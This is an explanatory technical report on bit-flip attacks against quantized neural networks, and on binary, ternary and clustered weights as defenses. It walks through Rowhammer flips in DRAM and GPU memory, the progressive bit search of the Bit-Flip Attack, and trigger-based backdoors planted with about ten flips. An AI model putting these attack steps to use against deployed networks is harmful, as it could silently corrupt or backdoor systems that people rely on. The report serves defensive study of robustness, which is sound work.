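# Binary, ternary and clustered weights as defenses against bit-flip attacks

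## What is a bit-flip attack, and what are binary, ternary and clustered weights?

A neural network computes its output from its input using weights, numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the network is in use. Even a modest image classifier has about ten million weights, which the computer running it stores in memory as bits. In a bit-flip attack, someone changes a few chosen bits of these weights from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 so that the network fails or misbehaves. The attack doesn't change the inputs. It also leaves the copy of the network on disk intact, so reloading the network usually removes both the damage and the evidence.

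An untargeted attack reduces the network's overall accuracy to the level of random guessing. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) defines a targeted attack as one that makes the network get specific inputs wrong while it stays accurate on the rest. A backdoor attack makes the error depend on a trigger, such as a small pattern that the attacker adds to an image. The network assigns any image with the pattern to the attacker's class and classifies other images as usual. For targeted and backdoor attacks, researchers report the attack success rate, the share of chosen inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

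One proposed defense is to train the network so that its weights take only two values (binary weights), take only three values (ternary weights), or group closely around a few values (clustered weights). This limits how far one flip can move a weight. Papers on this defense often conflate three quantities. The distance a flip moves a weight depends on the number format. The number of flips an attack needs depends on the network and the attack. The number and location of flips an attacker can actually make depend mostly on the memory chip.

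### How weights lie in memory

Training normally produces weights as floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent and a string of digits (the mantissa). Flipping the top bit of the exponent can multiply a weight by an enormous factor. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped that bit in a single random weight of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and the network stopped working. Because an attacker hardly needs a method to break floating-point networks, most of the research concerns quantized networks, which store weights as small integers.

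The common format has 8 bits. For each layer, the software divides the largest weight by 127 to get a step size, divides every weight in the layer by that step and rounds to a whole number. Memory then holds the integers, from -128 to 127, in a code named two's complement. With bits b7 down to b0, the integer is

-128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + 16·b4 + 8·b3 + 4·b2 + 2·b1 + b0.

The integer 21, for example, is 00010101. If b7, the most significant bit, flips, the integer becomes -107. This moves the weight by 128 steps, the largest change one flip can make. Rounding to 8 bits reduces accuracy only slightly. ResNet-18 scores 69.76% on ImageNet (a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes) with floating-point weights and 69.50% with 8-bit weights.

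### Rowhammer

Rowhammer lets an attacker flip bits in another program's memory without permission to write there. Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row at a regular interval, typically 64 milliseconds. To read a row, the chip has to activate it. By activating only their own rows, many thousands of times in quick succession, an attacker can make the cells in nearby rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips.

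In the first systematic study of the effect, in 2014, researchers found errors in 110 of 129 memory modules made by three manufacturers between 2008 and 2014 (*RowHammer*, 2019). The *Retrospective* (2023) on that study reports that industry responded by changing both memory controllers and chips. Newer memory detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbors early. Some systems also add error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the memory repair any single flip in a small block and detect two. Researchers have since found ways to bypass both defenses.

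Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and the attacker cannot choose which. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, profiled 128 megabytes of memory and found 381,962 flippable cells, or 0.036% of the total. That is plenty if any flip will do, but an attack on a network usually needs particular bits. A memory page is 4,096 bytes, so it holds 4,096 8-bit weights. Tol and colleagues calculated the chance that at least one page in the 128 megabytes has weak cells at all the positions the attacker needs. The chance is close to 100% for one position, about 3% for two in the same page, and about 0.003% for three, so they planned for one flip per page.

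### What the attacker knows

The usual threat model assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and every weight. The attacker also has a small batch of suitable inputs, but not the training data. They run an ordinary program, without administrator rights, on a machine whose physical memory it shares with the victim. They can flip only a few bits, because weak memory cells are rare and each flip takes time.

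*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) gives two reasons for assuming that an attacker knows every weight. Many services run publicly available pre-trained models, and other researchers have extracted private weights through side channels, such as a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions. The assumption is also a sensible worst case for testing a defense. Still, it matters in practice. Abumandour and colleagues compare ten earlier attacks, and the eight that change stored parameters all need some or all of the weights. The other two change the program's code and need no weights, but they must also flip specific bits. An attack computed from known weights also becomes outdated if the owner keeps training the network after deployment.

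### The 2019 attack and its 13 flips

Rakin and colleagues introduced the field's standard attack, the Bit-Flip Attack (BFA). It chooses which bits to flip through a procedure called progressive bit search. The search uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. BFA treats the network's outputs before the attack as the correct answers, so the attacker needs a batch of images (128 for the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, 256 for ImageNet) but no labels.

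1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit, that is, an estimate of how the loss would respond if the bit changed. From the formula for two's complement, the gradient for bit i is the gradient for the whole weight times the step size times 2^i, with a minus sign for the top bit. A flip is worth making only if it raises the loss: a 0 should become 1 where the gradient is positive, and a 1 should become 0 where it is negative.
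2. Within each layer, take the bit with the largest gradient in absolute value, flip it, run the batch through the network, record the loss and restore the bit.
3. Compare the recorded losses across layers, and make the flip that gave the highest one permanent.
4. Start again from the damaged network, with fresh gradients, until accuracy is down to guessing.

The second step is needed because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and a bit flip is a large change. The attack uses the gradient to narrow millions of bits down to one candidate per layer, then measures the effect of flipping each candidate to choose between them. It repeats the whole search after each flip so that later flips can build on earlier ones.

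The 8-bit ResNet-18 started at the 69.5% accuracy given above (the 69.8% in the paper's summary is the floating-point score). After 13 flips out of 93 million bits (the median of five runs with different batches), its accuracy was below 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 took 11 flips each, and AlexNet, an older design, took 17. Flipping 100 random bits in ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the damage depended almost entirely on which bits were flipped.

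The GitHub user elliothe published the attack's code in *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*, with a log of the first two steps of such a run. The first flip changed a weight in the first layer from 21 to -107, and accuracy fell from 69.5% to 67.5%. The second changed a weight from -1 to 127, and accuracy fell to 59.8%. Finding each bit took about two seconds.

In their 2019 paper, Rakin and colleagues also attacked networks with 6-bit and 4-bit weights on CIFAR-10 and found no clear relation between the number of bits and the number of flips needed. ResNet-20 took a median of 10 flips at 8 bits and 7 at 4 bits, while ResNet-44 took 11 and 15. A modest cut in the number of possible weight values therefore did not protect the networks, so using only two or three values needs a separate justification. Rakin and colleagues also tried training a network on copies of itself with one bit flipped, by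 analogy with a standard defense against manipulated inputs. This did not help because, with so many bits to choose from, some damaging ones always remained.

### From simulation to real memory

BFA is a search algorithm, and its 2019 results assume that any bit can flip. Yao and colleagues carried out such an attack on a real machine, and say they were the first to do so against quantized networks. Their search considers only bits that can be flipped in the machine's memory. In 12 combinations of network and dataset, between 2 and 24 flips brought accuracy close to random guessing, within minutes once the preparation was done. They also found that extra flips beyond the chosen ones tended to reduce the damage.

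Their memory module was very vulnerable, with about 600,000 flippable bits, so they repeated the experiment on versions of its profile with fewer weak cells. With 0.1% of the weak cells left, the attack still succeeded on two large networks, AlexNet and VGG-11. It failed on ResNet-20, which has only about 270,000 weights and so gives the attacker few memory pages to choose from. The search needed 20 flips for ResNet-20 when it ignored the limits of the memory, so the attack failed because the attacker could not make the necessary flips, not because the network had become more robust.

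Tol and colleagues did the same for backdoors, using Rowhammer to change 10 of the 2.2 million bits of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They report two slightly different results, one with 89% accuracy on ordinary images and a 92% attack success rate, the other with 91% and 94%. In both cases, the network appeared to work normally when tested without the trigger.

Until 2025 all of this concerned the memory of ordinary processors, but large networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) hammered four banks of memory on each of three NVIDIA GPUs, for thirty hours per bank. They got eight flips on the A6000 and none on the A100 or the RTX 3080. They tried four of the flips on five ImageNet classifiers. Two hit the top exponent bit of a weight and, in the worst of 50 attempts per flip, cut every classifier's accuracy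 to about 0.1%, though one of these flips needed only eight attempts on average. The other two hit the mantissa and changed almost nothing. The weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, the easy target described earlier, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about GPU memory than about quantized networks. ECC was off, and it would have corrected all the flips because each was a single-bit error.

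In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a more intense way of hammering and measured between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with ECC off, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 work. That is roughly 8 to 44 flips per million bits, a range that includes the median of 33 per million that Abumandour and colleagues cite for 40 modules of ordinary DDR4 memory. With ECC on, the A6000 still had about one uncorrectable error per hour of hammering. The team's attacks use these flips to crash the GPU or gain administrator rights, not to degrade a model. In August, the research-computing consortium OSG (2026) told its security contacts that NVIDIA had since updated its guidance.

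At a rate of 33 per million, about 3,000 weak cells would lie under the 93 million bits of an 8-bit ResNet-18, far more than the 13 flips required. The difficulty for an attack like BFA is therefore getting the right bits onto the right cells. A defense that raises the required number of flips from 13 to a few hundred makes this much harder, even though the memory has enough weak cells for hundreds of flips.

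### Counting flips to failure

Most papers on defenses measure robustness as the number of bit flips an attack needs to reduce accuracy to random guessing, which this report calls flips to failure. The measure is useful, but each value applies to one network under one attack and depends on choices that are easy to overlook.

ResNet-18 on ImageNet took 13 flips in the BFA paper and 24 in DeepHammer, both with 8-bit weights. DeepHammer's attack runs on real memory, which rules out some of the best bits, but this can't explain the whole difference, because ResNet-20 took a median of 10 flips in the BFA paper and 20 in DeepHammer with the memory constraint removed. DeepHammer's ResNet-20 came from a different training run and started from lower accuracy, and the search was not identical. The BFA paper also gives the median of five runs for ImageNet, while DeepHammer gives the smallest count among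 several solutions. For VGG-16, another image classifier, the three solutions printed in DeepHammer have 13, 18 and 20 flips.

The number of bit flips needed to break a network also depends on when the experimenter stops counting. Rakin and colleagues count a network as failed when its accuracy falls below 11% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, or below 0.2% on ImageNet. In elliothe's log, a single flip takes MobileNet-V2, a compact classifier for phones, from 71.1% to 0.24%, which is not yet a failure under the ImageNet rule. An experimenter who gives up after a fixed number of flips learns only a lower bound. Yao and colleagues doubled the width of ResNet-20 and stopped at 30 flips with accuracy at 14.2%, so its count is more than 30, but the experiment doesn't show how much more. A count for an untargeted attack also does not carry over to backdoors, which have a different goal and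 may need different bits.

### Binary, ternary and clustered weights

Yao and colleagues tested whether guarding the most dangerous bits would protect VGG-16. They searched for the most damaging bits, declared them off limits, and searched again, repeating this for ten rounds. The attack hardly got weaker. If there are too many dangerous bits to guard, the remaining option at the level of the network is to make every bit less dangerous, which is the aim of restricting the values that weights can take.

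A binary weight is stored as one bit, which represents +1 or -1. The network usually multiplies it by a scaling factor α, a higher-precision number shared by a whole layer or channel, so the effective weight is +α or -α. A common choice for α is the average absolute value of the weights that the binary ones replace. ResNet-18 needs about 11.7 million bits for its weights in this format, compared with 93.5 million in the 8-bit version. Flipping the bit can only reverse the weight's sign.

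A ternary weight is -1, 0 or +1, again usually times a scaling factor. Weights close to zero become 0, and the rest keep only their sign. The simplest storage uses two bits per weight, which leaves one of the four bit patterns unused. A more compact format packs five ternary weights into one byte, which works because they have 243 possible combinations and a byte has 256.

Clustered weights, unlike binary and ternary weights, are still 8-bit integers. Piece-wise clustering adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the distance between each positive weight in a layer and the average of that layer's positive weights, and does the same for the negative weights. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty; elliothe's code uses 0.001 as an example. After training, the layer's weights form two clusters, one on each side of zero. The penalty applies only during training, so flipping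 a weight's most significant bit can still move it 128 steps away from its cluster.

Binary weights also require a special training method. Rounding a trained network to 8 bits barely reduces its accuracy, as the ResNet-18 figures above showed, but rounding it to one bit normally ruins it, so the network has to be trained or retrained with binary weights. Ordinary training changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which is impossible for a weight that can only be +1 or -1. The sign function that turns a real number into +1 or -1 is flat except for its jump at zero, so its gradient is zero everywhere else and can't guide training.

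The standard remedy keeps two versions of each weight. The latent weight is an ordinary real number that exists only during training. The binary weight, which the network uses to compute its output, is the sign of the latent weight times the scaling factor. Training treats the sign function as if its slope were 1 (often only while the latent weight is between -1 and 1) and applies the resulting update to the latent weight, so small updates can add up until the sign changes. For example, if a latent weight is 0.03, an update of -0.02 leaves it at 0.01, which is still positive, and a second such update takes it to -0.01, which makes the binary weight negative. This approximation is called the straight-through estimator, and Rakin and colleagues also used it for rounding in their multi-bit networks.

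After training, the developer discards the latent weights, so an attacker can flip bits only in the single-bit weights, the scaling factors and whatever else the network keeps in higher precision.

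## Why might fewer weight values make each flip less harmful?

Whether two or three weight values are safer than 256 depends on how far a flip can move a weight relative to the size of the other weights in the layer. In the calculations below, the flips of individual 8-bit weights in ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 come from elliothe's log of attacks. The layers and their figures are made up to illustrate the mechanism.

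### The top bit of an 8-bit weight

Flipping the most significant bit moves a weight 128 steps across zero, lowering zero and positive weights and raising negative ones. The magnitudes before and after the flip therefore add up to 128. In elliothe's log, the flips increased the magnitude of small weights. Besides the two in ResNet-18 described earlier, one flip changed -41 to 87 in MobileNet-V2. Large weights shrink in magnitude instead, so 127 would become -1.

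Weights near zero are the best targets because a single flip can move them far in either direction. The 8-bit integer 0 can drop to -128 through its top bit or rise to 64 through the next one, so the attacker can use whichever direction raises the loss. The integer 100 can fall by 128, but no single flip raises it by more than 16. The starting value doesn't change the effect of a given move, since a neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For a given input, a move of 128 steps changes the sum by the same amount wherever the weight started. Small weights are also the most common, since the weights of a trained layer usually form a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero. After the flip, such a weight is among the largest in its layer, and an input that barely affected the sum can dominate it.

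Attacks favor the top bit. In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) ran 3,700 attacks on 8-bit image classifiers, using BFA and two targeted methods. Of the 158,310 resulting weight changes, 80.4% involved the top bit, which makes up one-eighth of the stored bits. On 4-bit networks, where the top bit makes up one-quarter of the stored bits, the share was 71.4%.

The damage also depends on which weight is flipped, not only on how far it moves. All three logged flips moved a weight by 128 steps, but the two in ResNet-18 each lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, while the one in MobileNet-V2 almost reduced the network to guessing. The MobileNet weight belongs to a filter that has only nine weights and processes a single channel (one of the parallel feature maps that pass between layers), so one oversized weight easily swamps the other eight. *ZeBRA* (Park, Kwon and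 colleagues, 2021) explains that the error then spreads because the next layer mixes all the channels, so one channel with very large values distorts every output of that layer.

### Comparing 8-bit and binary weights in the same unit

Comparisons of binary and 8-bit weights often use stored values. In *Bit-by-Bit*, Kundu, Das and colleagues contrast the largest error in a binary weight, which is 2, with the error of 128 when a flip changes an 8-bit weight from 123 to -5. These numbers have different units. The binary error is two scaling factors, or about twice the size of a typical weight. The 8-bit error is 128 steps, and since a step is the layer's largest weight divided by 127, the error is about the size of that largest weight. The relative size of the two errors therefore depends on how the largest weight in a layer compares with a typical one.

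Suppose a layer's weights follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, and the largest weight is 4s. One step between 8-bit values is then 4s/127, or about 0.03s. A weight of 0.1s is stored as the integer 3, and flipping its top bit gives -125, which is about -3.9s. The flip moves the weight by about 4.0s, and it would move any other weight in the layer by the same distance.

If the same layer is made binary, with the average absolute value of its weights as the scaling factor (about 0.8s on this curve), every weight becomes either +0.8s or -0.8s, and a flip moves it by 1.6s. The worst flip is therefore about 2.5 times smaller than in the 8-bit layer. This is an improvement, but much less than the factor of 64 you would get by comparing the stored values.

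*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses a standard approximation in which a trained network's loss rises with the square of the distance a weight moves, multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to that weight. By this estimate, a move that is 2.5 times shorter would do about 6.4 times less damage. However, the approximation is reliable only for small changes, and a bit flip is a large one.

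The choice of 4s for the largest weight also matters. On a perfect bell curve, about one weight in 16,000 lies beyond 4s, and a layer with two million weights would probably have one beyond 5s. Real layers can also have extreme outliers. A single outlier makes the step larger for the whole layer, so a top-bit flip moves any weight further, while the average absolute weight hardly changes. The table gives the distance as a multiple of that average, and a binary flip always moves a weight by 2 of these units.

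| Weights in the layer | Distance of a top-bit flip (8-bit) | Compared with a binary flip |
|---|---|---|
| All the same size, positive or negative | 1.0 | 0.5 times |
| Spread evenly between the two extremes | 2.0 | 1.0 times |
| Bell curve, largest weight 4s | 5.1 | 2.5 times |
| Bell curve, largest weight 5s | 6.3 | 3.2 times |
| Bell curve with one outlier at 10s | 12.6 | 6.3 times |
| Bell curve with one outlier at 20s | 25.3 | 12.6 times |

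Binary weights therefore help most in layers with outliers. The same reasoning explains why Rakin and colleagues got no clear protection from 4-bit weights in 2019. Those weights have fewer values than 8-bit weights but cover the same range. Flipping the top bit of a 4-bit weight moves it by 8 steps, each one-seventh of the largest weight. That is 1.14 times the largest weight, slightly further than the same flip moves an 8-bit weight.

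The advantage of binary weights also depends on someone choosing the worst bit. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected error when every stored bit has the same small chance p of flipping, as it might from radiation or low voltage. The expected squared error in a weight is roughly p times the sum of the squared changes from flipping each bit. For 8-bit integers, that sum is 21,845, and the top bit accounts for three-quarters of it. For a binary weight of +1 or -1, it is 4. The paper ranks binary weights as the most resilient of the number formats it compares.

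In the bell-curve layer with a largest weight of 4s, these sums are about 21.7s² for 8-bit weights and 2.5s² for binary ones, a ratio of 8.5. But an 8-bit weight also has eight times as many bits that can flip, so the typical error per flip (the square root of the average squared error) is almost the same, about 1.65s for the 8-bit weight and 1.6s for the binary one. Binary weights therefore do better against random errors almost entirely because they have fewer bits to hit. A flip in a binary weight is much less harmful than one in an 8-bit weight only when an attacker picks the 8-bit weight's top bit.

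### Clustered weights

The first row of the table is the ideal result of piece-wise clustering, where every positive weight in a layer equals some value c and every negative weight equals -c. Memory holds these as 127 and -127. Flipping the top bit turns 127 into -1 and -127 into 1, which moves the weight by about c, to almost zero. Flipping the next bit down turns 127 into 63, a move of about half of c. No single flip can make a weight noticeably larger in magnitude, and the layer has no weights near zero, which a flip could make much larger.

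By this arithmetic, a flip does less harm with ideal clustering than with binary weights. Flipping a binary weight reverses its sign, which moves it by 2c, while flipping a clustered weight only stops it from contributing.

Real clusters are not this tight, and the protection weakens quickly as the largest weight moves away from c. If one weight in the layer is 2c, the step doubles, and a typical positive weight is stored as 64. A top-bit flip turns it into -64, the same reversal as in a binary network. If the largest weight is 4c, a typical weight is stored as 32 and flips to -96, so it goes from c to about -3c. The clustering penalty pulls outliers inward, but it competes with the rest of the training loss and sets no upper limit on weight size, whereas the binary format does. This may be why *RA-BNN* (2021), in its review of earlier defenses, finds binary weights the most effective.

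### Ternary weights

Suppose a ternary network stores each weight in two bits, with 00 for -1, 01 for 0, 10 for +1 and 11 unassigned. Each weight then has two possible flips.

| Weight before the flip | After flipping the right-hand bit | After flipping the left-hand bit |
|---|---|---|
| -1 (00) | 0 (01) | +1 (10) |
| 0 (01) | -1 (00) | unused pattern (11) |
| +1 (10) | unused pattern (11) | -1 (00) |

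The effect of the unused pattern, 11, depends on the software. A program that computes each weight by subtracting 1 from the stored number would read 11 as +2, a value the network never used in training. A program that treats 11 as 0 would avoid this. In both cases, a single flip changes a weight by at most twice the scaling factor, the same limit as for binary weights.

The scaling factor is larger for ternary weights than for binary ones, though, because it is the average size of only the weights that did not become 0. If training sets every weight in the bell-curve layer with an absolute value below 0.5s to 0, 38% of the weights become 0 and the rest have an average absolute value of about 1.14s. The worst flip then moves a weight by about 2.3s, compared with 1.6s for binary weights and 4.0s for 8-bit ones. Flipping a 0 to -1 moves the weight by 1.14s and gives influence to an input that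 had none, which is a milder version of what happens to near-zero weights in the 8-bit format.

Packing ternary weights more tightly can undo part of this benefit, because one flip may then change several weights. *Bitnet.cpp* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes software for running ternary language models. One of the software's formats stores three weights in five bits. Four of the bits select a combination of values, and the fifth gives the sign of the whole group, so flipping the fifth bit reverses the sign of every non-zero weight in the group.

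Storing five weights in one byte can have a similar effect. Suppose the byte stores a five-digit number in base 3, whose digits 0, 1 and 2 stand for -1, 0 and +1. Five weights of -1 are then stored as 0. Flipping the top bit of the byte makes it 128, which is 11202 in base 3, so the weights become 0, 0, +1, -1 and +1. One flip changes four of the five weights, by a total of six scaling factors.

### Codebooks of shared values

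A layer with clustered weights can also keep a short list of shared values, called a codebook, and store each weight as the index of one entry. With 16 entries, each index needs four bits.

Flipping a bit of an index switches one weight to another codebook entry, so the weight stays within the codebook's range. That isn't much protection if the range is wide. If 16 entries run in order from -4s to 4s at equal distances, flipping the top bit of an index moves the weight by eight places, or about 4.3s. The size of the change depends on the order of the entries, which determines which values are one flip apart.

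Velčický and colleagues use this freedom in a defense that keeps the weight values but changes the bit patterns that represent them. In one version, they store 4-bit weights in seven bits, so that any two values that differ only in the top bit of the ordinary format differ in all seven bits of the new one. Turning 5 into -3 then takes seven flips instead of one. Their codes need 50% to 125% more memory. Unlike restricting weights to fewer values, which limits how far one flip can move a weight, this method increases the number of flips needed for the same move.

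Flipping a bit of a codebook entry is far more serious, because it changes every weight that uses the entry. In a layer with a million weights and 16 entries, one flip changes 62,500 weights on average. If the entries are stored in floating point, they are also vulnerable to the exponent flips described earlier.

Random errors will rarely hit the codebook. Its sixteen 16-bit entries take up 256 bits and the indices take up four million, so only about one random flip in 15,600 would land in the codebook. Bacellar and colleagues make the same calculation for the step size of an ordinary integer layer and the offset that some formats also store, and describe such errors as rare but potentially catastrophic. But an attacker can target the codebook, and Tol and colleagues estimate that a single required position is almost always available. The scaling factors of binary and ternary networks are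 shared in the same way, so they raise the same problem.

### Is every bit of a binary weight dangerous?

Flipping the lowest bit of an 8-bit weight moves the weight by a single step, so the bottom bits are almost harmless. A binary weight drops these bits and keeps only its sign, which Galil and colleagues argue is often the most damaging bit to flip in an image classifier.

The Deep Neural Lesion (DNL) attack needs no data and never runs the network. It reverses the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers, changing at most one weight per filter. In ResNet-50, two such flips reduced accuracy on ImageNet by 99.8%. Its designers suggest that early layers matter so much because they detect basic features such as edges. Reversing the sign of one large weight in an edge detector corrupts its output, and the error carries into every later layer.

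Other results in the same paper weaken the argument against binary weights. Galil and colleagues also flipped random sign bits in 48 ImageNet models, and for many of them even 100,000 flips did not consistently reduce accuracy, so a sign flip is not dangerous in itself. DNL relies on the size of the weight, because reversing a weight's sign moves it by twice its size. In the bell-curve layer, reversing the largest weight moves it by 8s, five times as far as any flip in the binary version. In a binary layer, weights with the same scaling factor are all the same size, so an attacker can't use size to choose which of them to flip.

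Binary storage does not add sign bits. An 8-bit ResNet-18 has about 93.5 million bits, of which 11.7 million are top bits, while a binary one has 11.7 million bits in total, all of them sign bits. At the rate of 33 weak cells per million bits cited earlier, about 390 of these top or sign bits would sit in weak cells in each network.

The more serious objection is that a weight's importance also depends on which layer it is in. In ShuffleNetV2, another compact classifier, the largest weights are in the later layers. Reversing the largest weight in the whole network reduced its accuracy by only 0.13%, while reversing the largest one in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%. Making all the weights in a layer the same size doesn't remove such differences between layers, so some binary weights will still matter much more than others. An attacker could look for them with a better method than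 ranking by size.

In an appendix to their preprint, *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), Galil and colleagues also tested DNL on a binarized ResNet-18. The network lost 0.14% of its accuracy after one flip, 12.9% after two, 60.7% after three and 96.5% after ten. They conclude that binary weights alone offer negligible protection. Whether the result supports that conclusion depends on which weights DNL flipped. Binary versions of ResNet-18 usually keep the first and last layers in higher precision, and an attack that looks for large weights in early layers is likely to start with the first one. If DNL did so here, the experiment showed that a partly binary network is only as robust as its high-precision layers, and it provides little evidence about the binary weights themselves.

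### Fewer bits, binary activations and wider layers

How far a flip moves a weight can explain only part of the measured benefit. In *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) proposed binary and clustered weights as defenses and reported that BFA needed 19 times as many flips on one network and 480 times as many on another. A move 2.5 times shorter, or even damage 6.4 times smaller, would not obviously produce increases that large. Some other properties of binary networks also make an attack harder.

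One reason is that an attacker has fewer options. Flipping a binary weight of +0.8s can only lower it, which doesn't help the attacker if the loss rises when the weight goes up. In the 8-bit layer, flipping the second-highest bit raises most positive weights by 64 steps, or about 2.0s, which is more than a binary flip moves a weight even in the useful direction.

A binary network also uses less memory, which can limit how many flips are physically possible. Tol and colleagues, who planned for one flip per memory page, point out that the number of flips then can't exceed the number of pages the network fills. An 8-bit ResNet-20 with 270,000 weights fills 66 pages, while a binary one fills nine.

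The activation function, which a network applies to each neuron's sum before passing the result on, can also block errors. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Bacellar and colleagues show that ReLU does not reduce an error that raises a positive sum, however large the error is. Networks with binary activations pass on only the sign of the sum, so a flipped weight affects later layers only if it changes that sign.

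For example, suppose a neuron has 512 inputs, and every weight and input is +1 or -1. If the inputs are random, the sum typically has a magnitude of about 23 (the square root of 512). Flipping one weight changes the sum by 2, which changes its sign for only about 3.5% of inputs. If the weights were 8-bit numbers from the bell-curve layer, flipping a top bit would change the sign for about 7%. An attacker can do better than these averages by choosing neurons whose sums are often close to zero for real images.

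Wider layers should help because each weight has a smaller share in the result. In the same example with 2,048 weights, the typical sum is about 45, and one flip changes the sign for only about 1.8% of inputs.

Bacellar and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that very wide, densely connected layers are more vulnerable. Their model assumes a fixed error rate, so a neuron with four times as many inputs also has four times as many flipped weights, and errors in the same direction add up. But an attacker limited to a fixed number of flips can't make more of them in a wider layer. The evidence from deliberate attacks fits this second case. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022), every attack tested needed more flips when the network was twice as wide.

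## What did the first binarization and weight-clustering defenses achieve?

He and colleagues published both defenses in 2020, a year after BFA. The large increases mentioned in the previous section come from two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Binary weights required 19.3 times as many flips as 8-bit weights on ResNet-20 and 480.1 times as many on VGG-11. *Efficient and Secure Deep Learning Inference System* (He, 2020), the first author's doctoral dissertation, gives the counts behind these ratios and the accuracy lost with each defense. A later paper by some of the same researchers reported a much smaller advantage on ResNet-20, about 4.5 times, and most of the difference remains unexplained.

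### What the attack does to a network

The group began by recording which bits BFA chose in five runs on each network. Most of the chosen weights were close to zero, and the flip made them large, for the reasons given in the previous section. Most of the flips were in the early layers, which the dissertation attributes to errors that grow as they pass through the rest of the network. As the flips added up, the network put more images in the same class, and after 12 flips ResNet-20 put almost all 10,000 test images there. The class depended heavily on the images the attacker used for the search.

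Binarization and clustering both address the first of these patterns, the tendency of attacks to flip bits in near-zero weights. Neither makes the early layers less important, so an attacker can still concentrate on them.

### Training with binary weights

Researchers had already developed binarization-aware training as a way to shrink networks, and He and colleagues reused it as a defense. The method keeps latent weights during training, as described earlier, and the network computes its output with

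binary weight = mean(|W|) × sign(w),

where w is one latent weight and W is the set of all latent weights in its layer. The mean is the layer's scaling factor. Many versions of the method stop updating a latent weight once it leaves the range from -1 to 1, but the group dropped this rule because the scaling factor made it unnecessary.

The dissertation gives two explanations for why this protects a network. First, a binary layer has no weights near zero, which are the ones BFA usually targets. Second, training with binary weights makes the network more tolerant of bit flips, because whenever an update pushes a latent weight across zero, the binary weight changes sign, just as it would in an attack. In ResNet-20, this happened to about 300 weights per update, roughly one in 900, even at a low learning rate.

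The second explanation is less convincing. Training follows the gradient to lower the loss, and it mostly reverses weights whose latent value was already close to zero, whereas BFA looks for the flips that raise the loss most. The group also tried running BFA while training an 8-bit ResNet-20, so that the network would learn to classify correctly despite those flips. This network failed after 9.6 flips on average, compared with 28 for the ordinary 8-bit version. The dissertation attributes this to the large number of damaging bit combinations, much as Rakin and colleagues did after a similar attempt in 2019. Since practice against the worst flips didn't help, practice against mostly harmless ones probably isn't the main reason that binary networks resist bit-flip attacks. Still, the group ran no experiment that separates the two explanations.

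### The clustering penalty

Binary weights lower accuracy, so the group also looked for a milder method that keeps several bits per weight but moves the weights away from zero. Piece-wise clustering trains the network to minimize

loss + λ × Σ ( ‖W⁺ - mean(W⁺)‖ + ‖W⁻ - mean(W⁻)‖ ),

where the sum runs over the layers, W⁺ is the set of positive weights in a layer, W⁻ is the set of negative ones, and λ is the clustering coefficient. The double bars stand for ordinary distance, so you square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

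Suppose a layer has the positive weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 and the negative weights -0.2 and -0.4. The positive weights have a mean of 0.4 and a distance from it of about 0.51. The negative weights have a mean of -0.3 and a distance from it of about 0.14. With λ = 0.001, the value in elliothe's example, the layer adds 0.00065 to the loss. Training can reduce this penalty by raising the 0.1 and lowering the 0.8. The group also used weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls every weight toward zero, so the two penalties push small weights in opposite directions.

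Clustering changes the weights' starting values but not how far a top-bit flip moves them, so the protection depends on how tightly training has clustered the weights. Elliothe's instructions advise against applying the clustering penalty to a binary network, where it would have no benefit because the weights in each binary layer already have the same magnitude.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For each network, the group ran BFA five times with different batches of 256 images and counted the flips until accuracy fell below 11%. The images came from the training set, which the attacker cannot access under the usual threat model. The 8-bit networks used quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training instead of only afterward. These are the averages for ResNet-20.

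| Weights | Clustering coefficient | Clean accuracy | Flips to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | none | 91.84% | 28.0 |
| 8-bit | 0.0005 | 91.29% | 46.4 |
| 8-bit | 0.001 | 90.02% | 58.8 |
| 8-bit | 0.005 | 85.58% | 43.5 |
| Binary | none | 88.36% | 541.2 |

With the best penalty coefficient, clustering doubled the number of bit flips needed to break the network and lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Binary weights increased the number of flips by a factor of 19 and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. A stronger clustering penalty did not match the protection of binary weights. With a coefficient of 0.005, the clustered network was less accurate than the binary one and easier to break than with a coefficient of 0.001.

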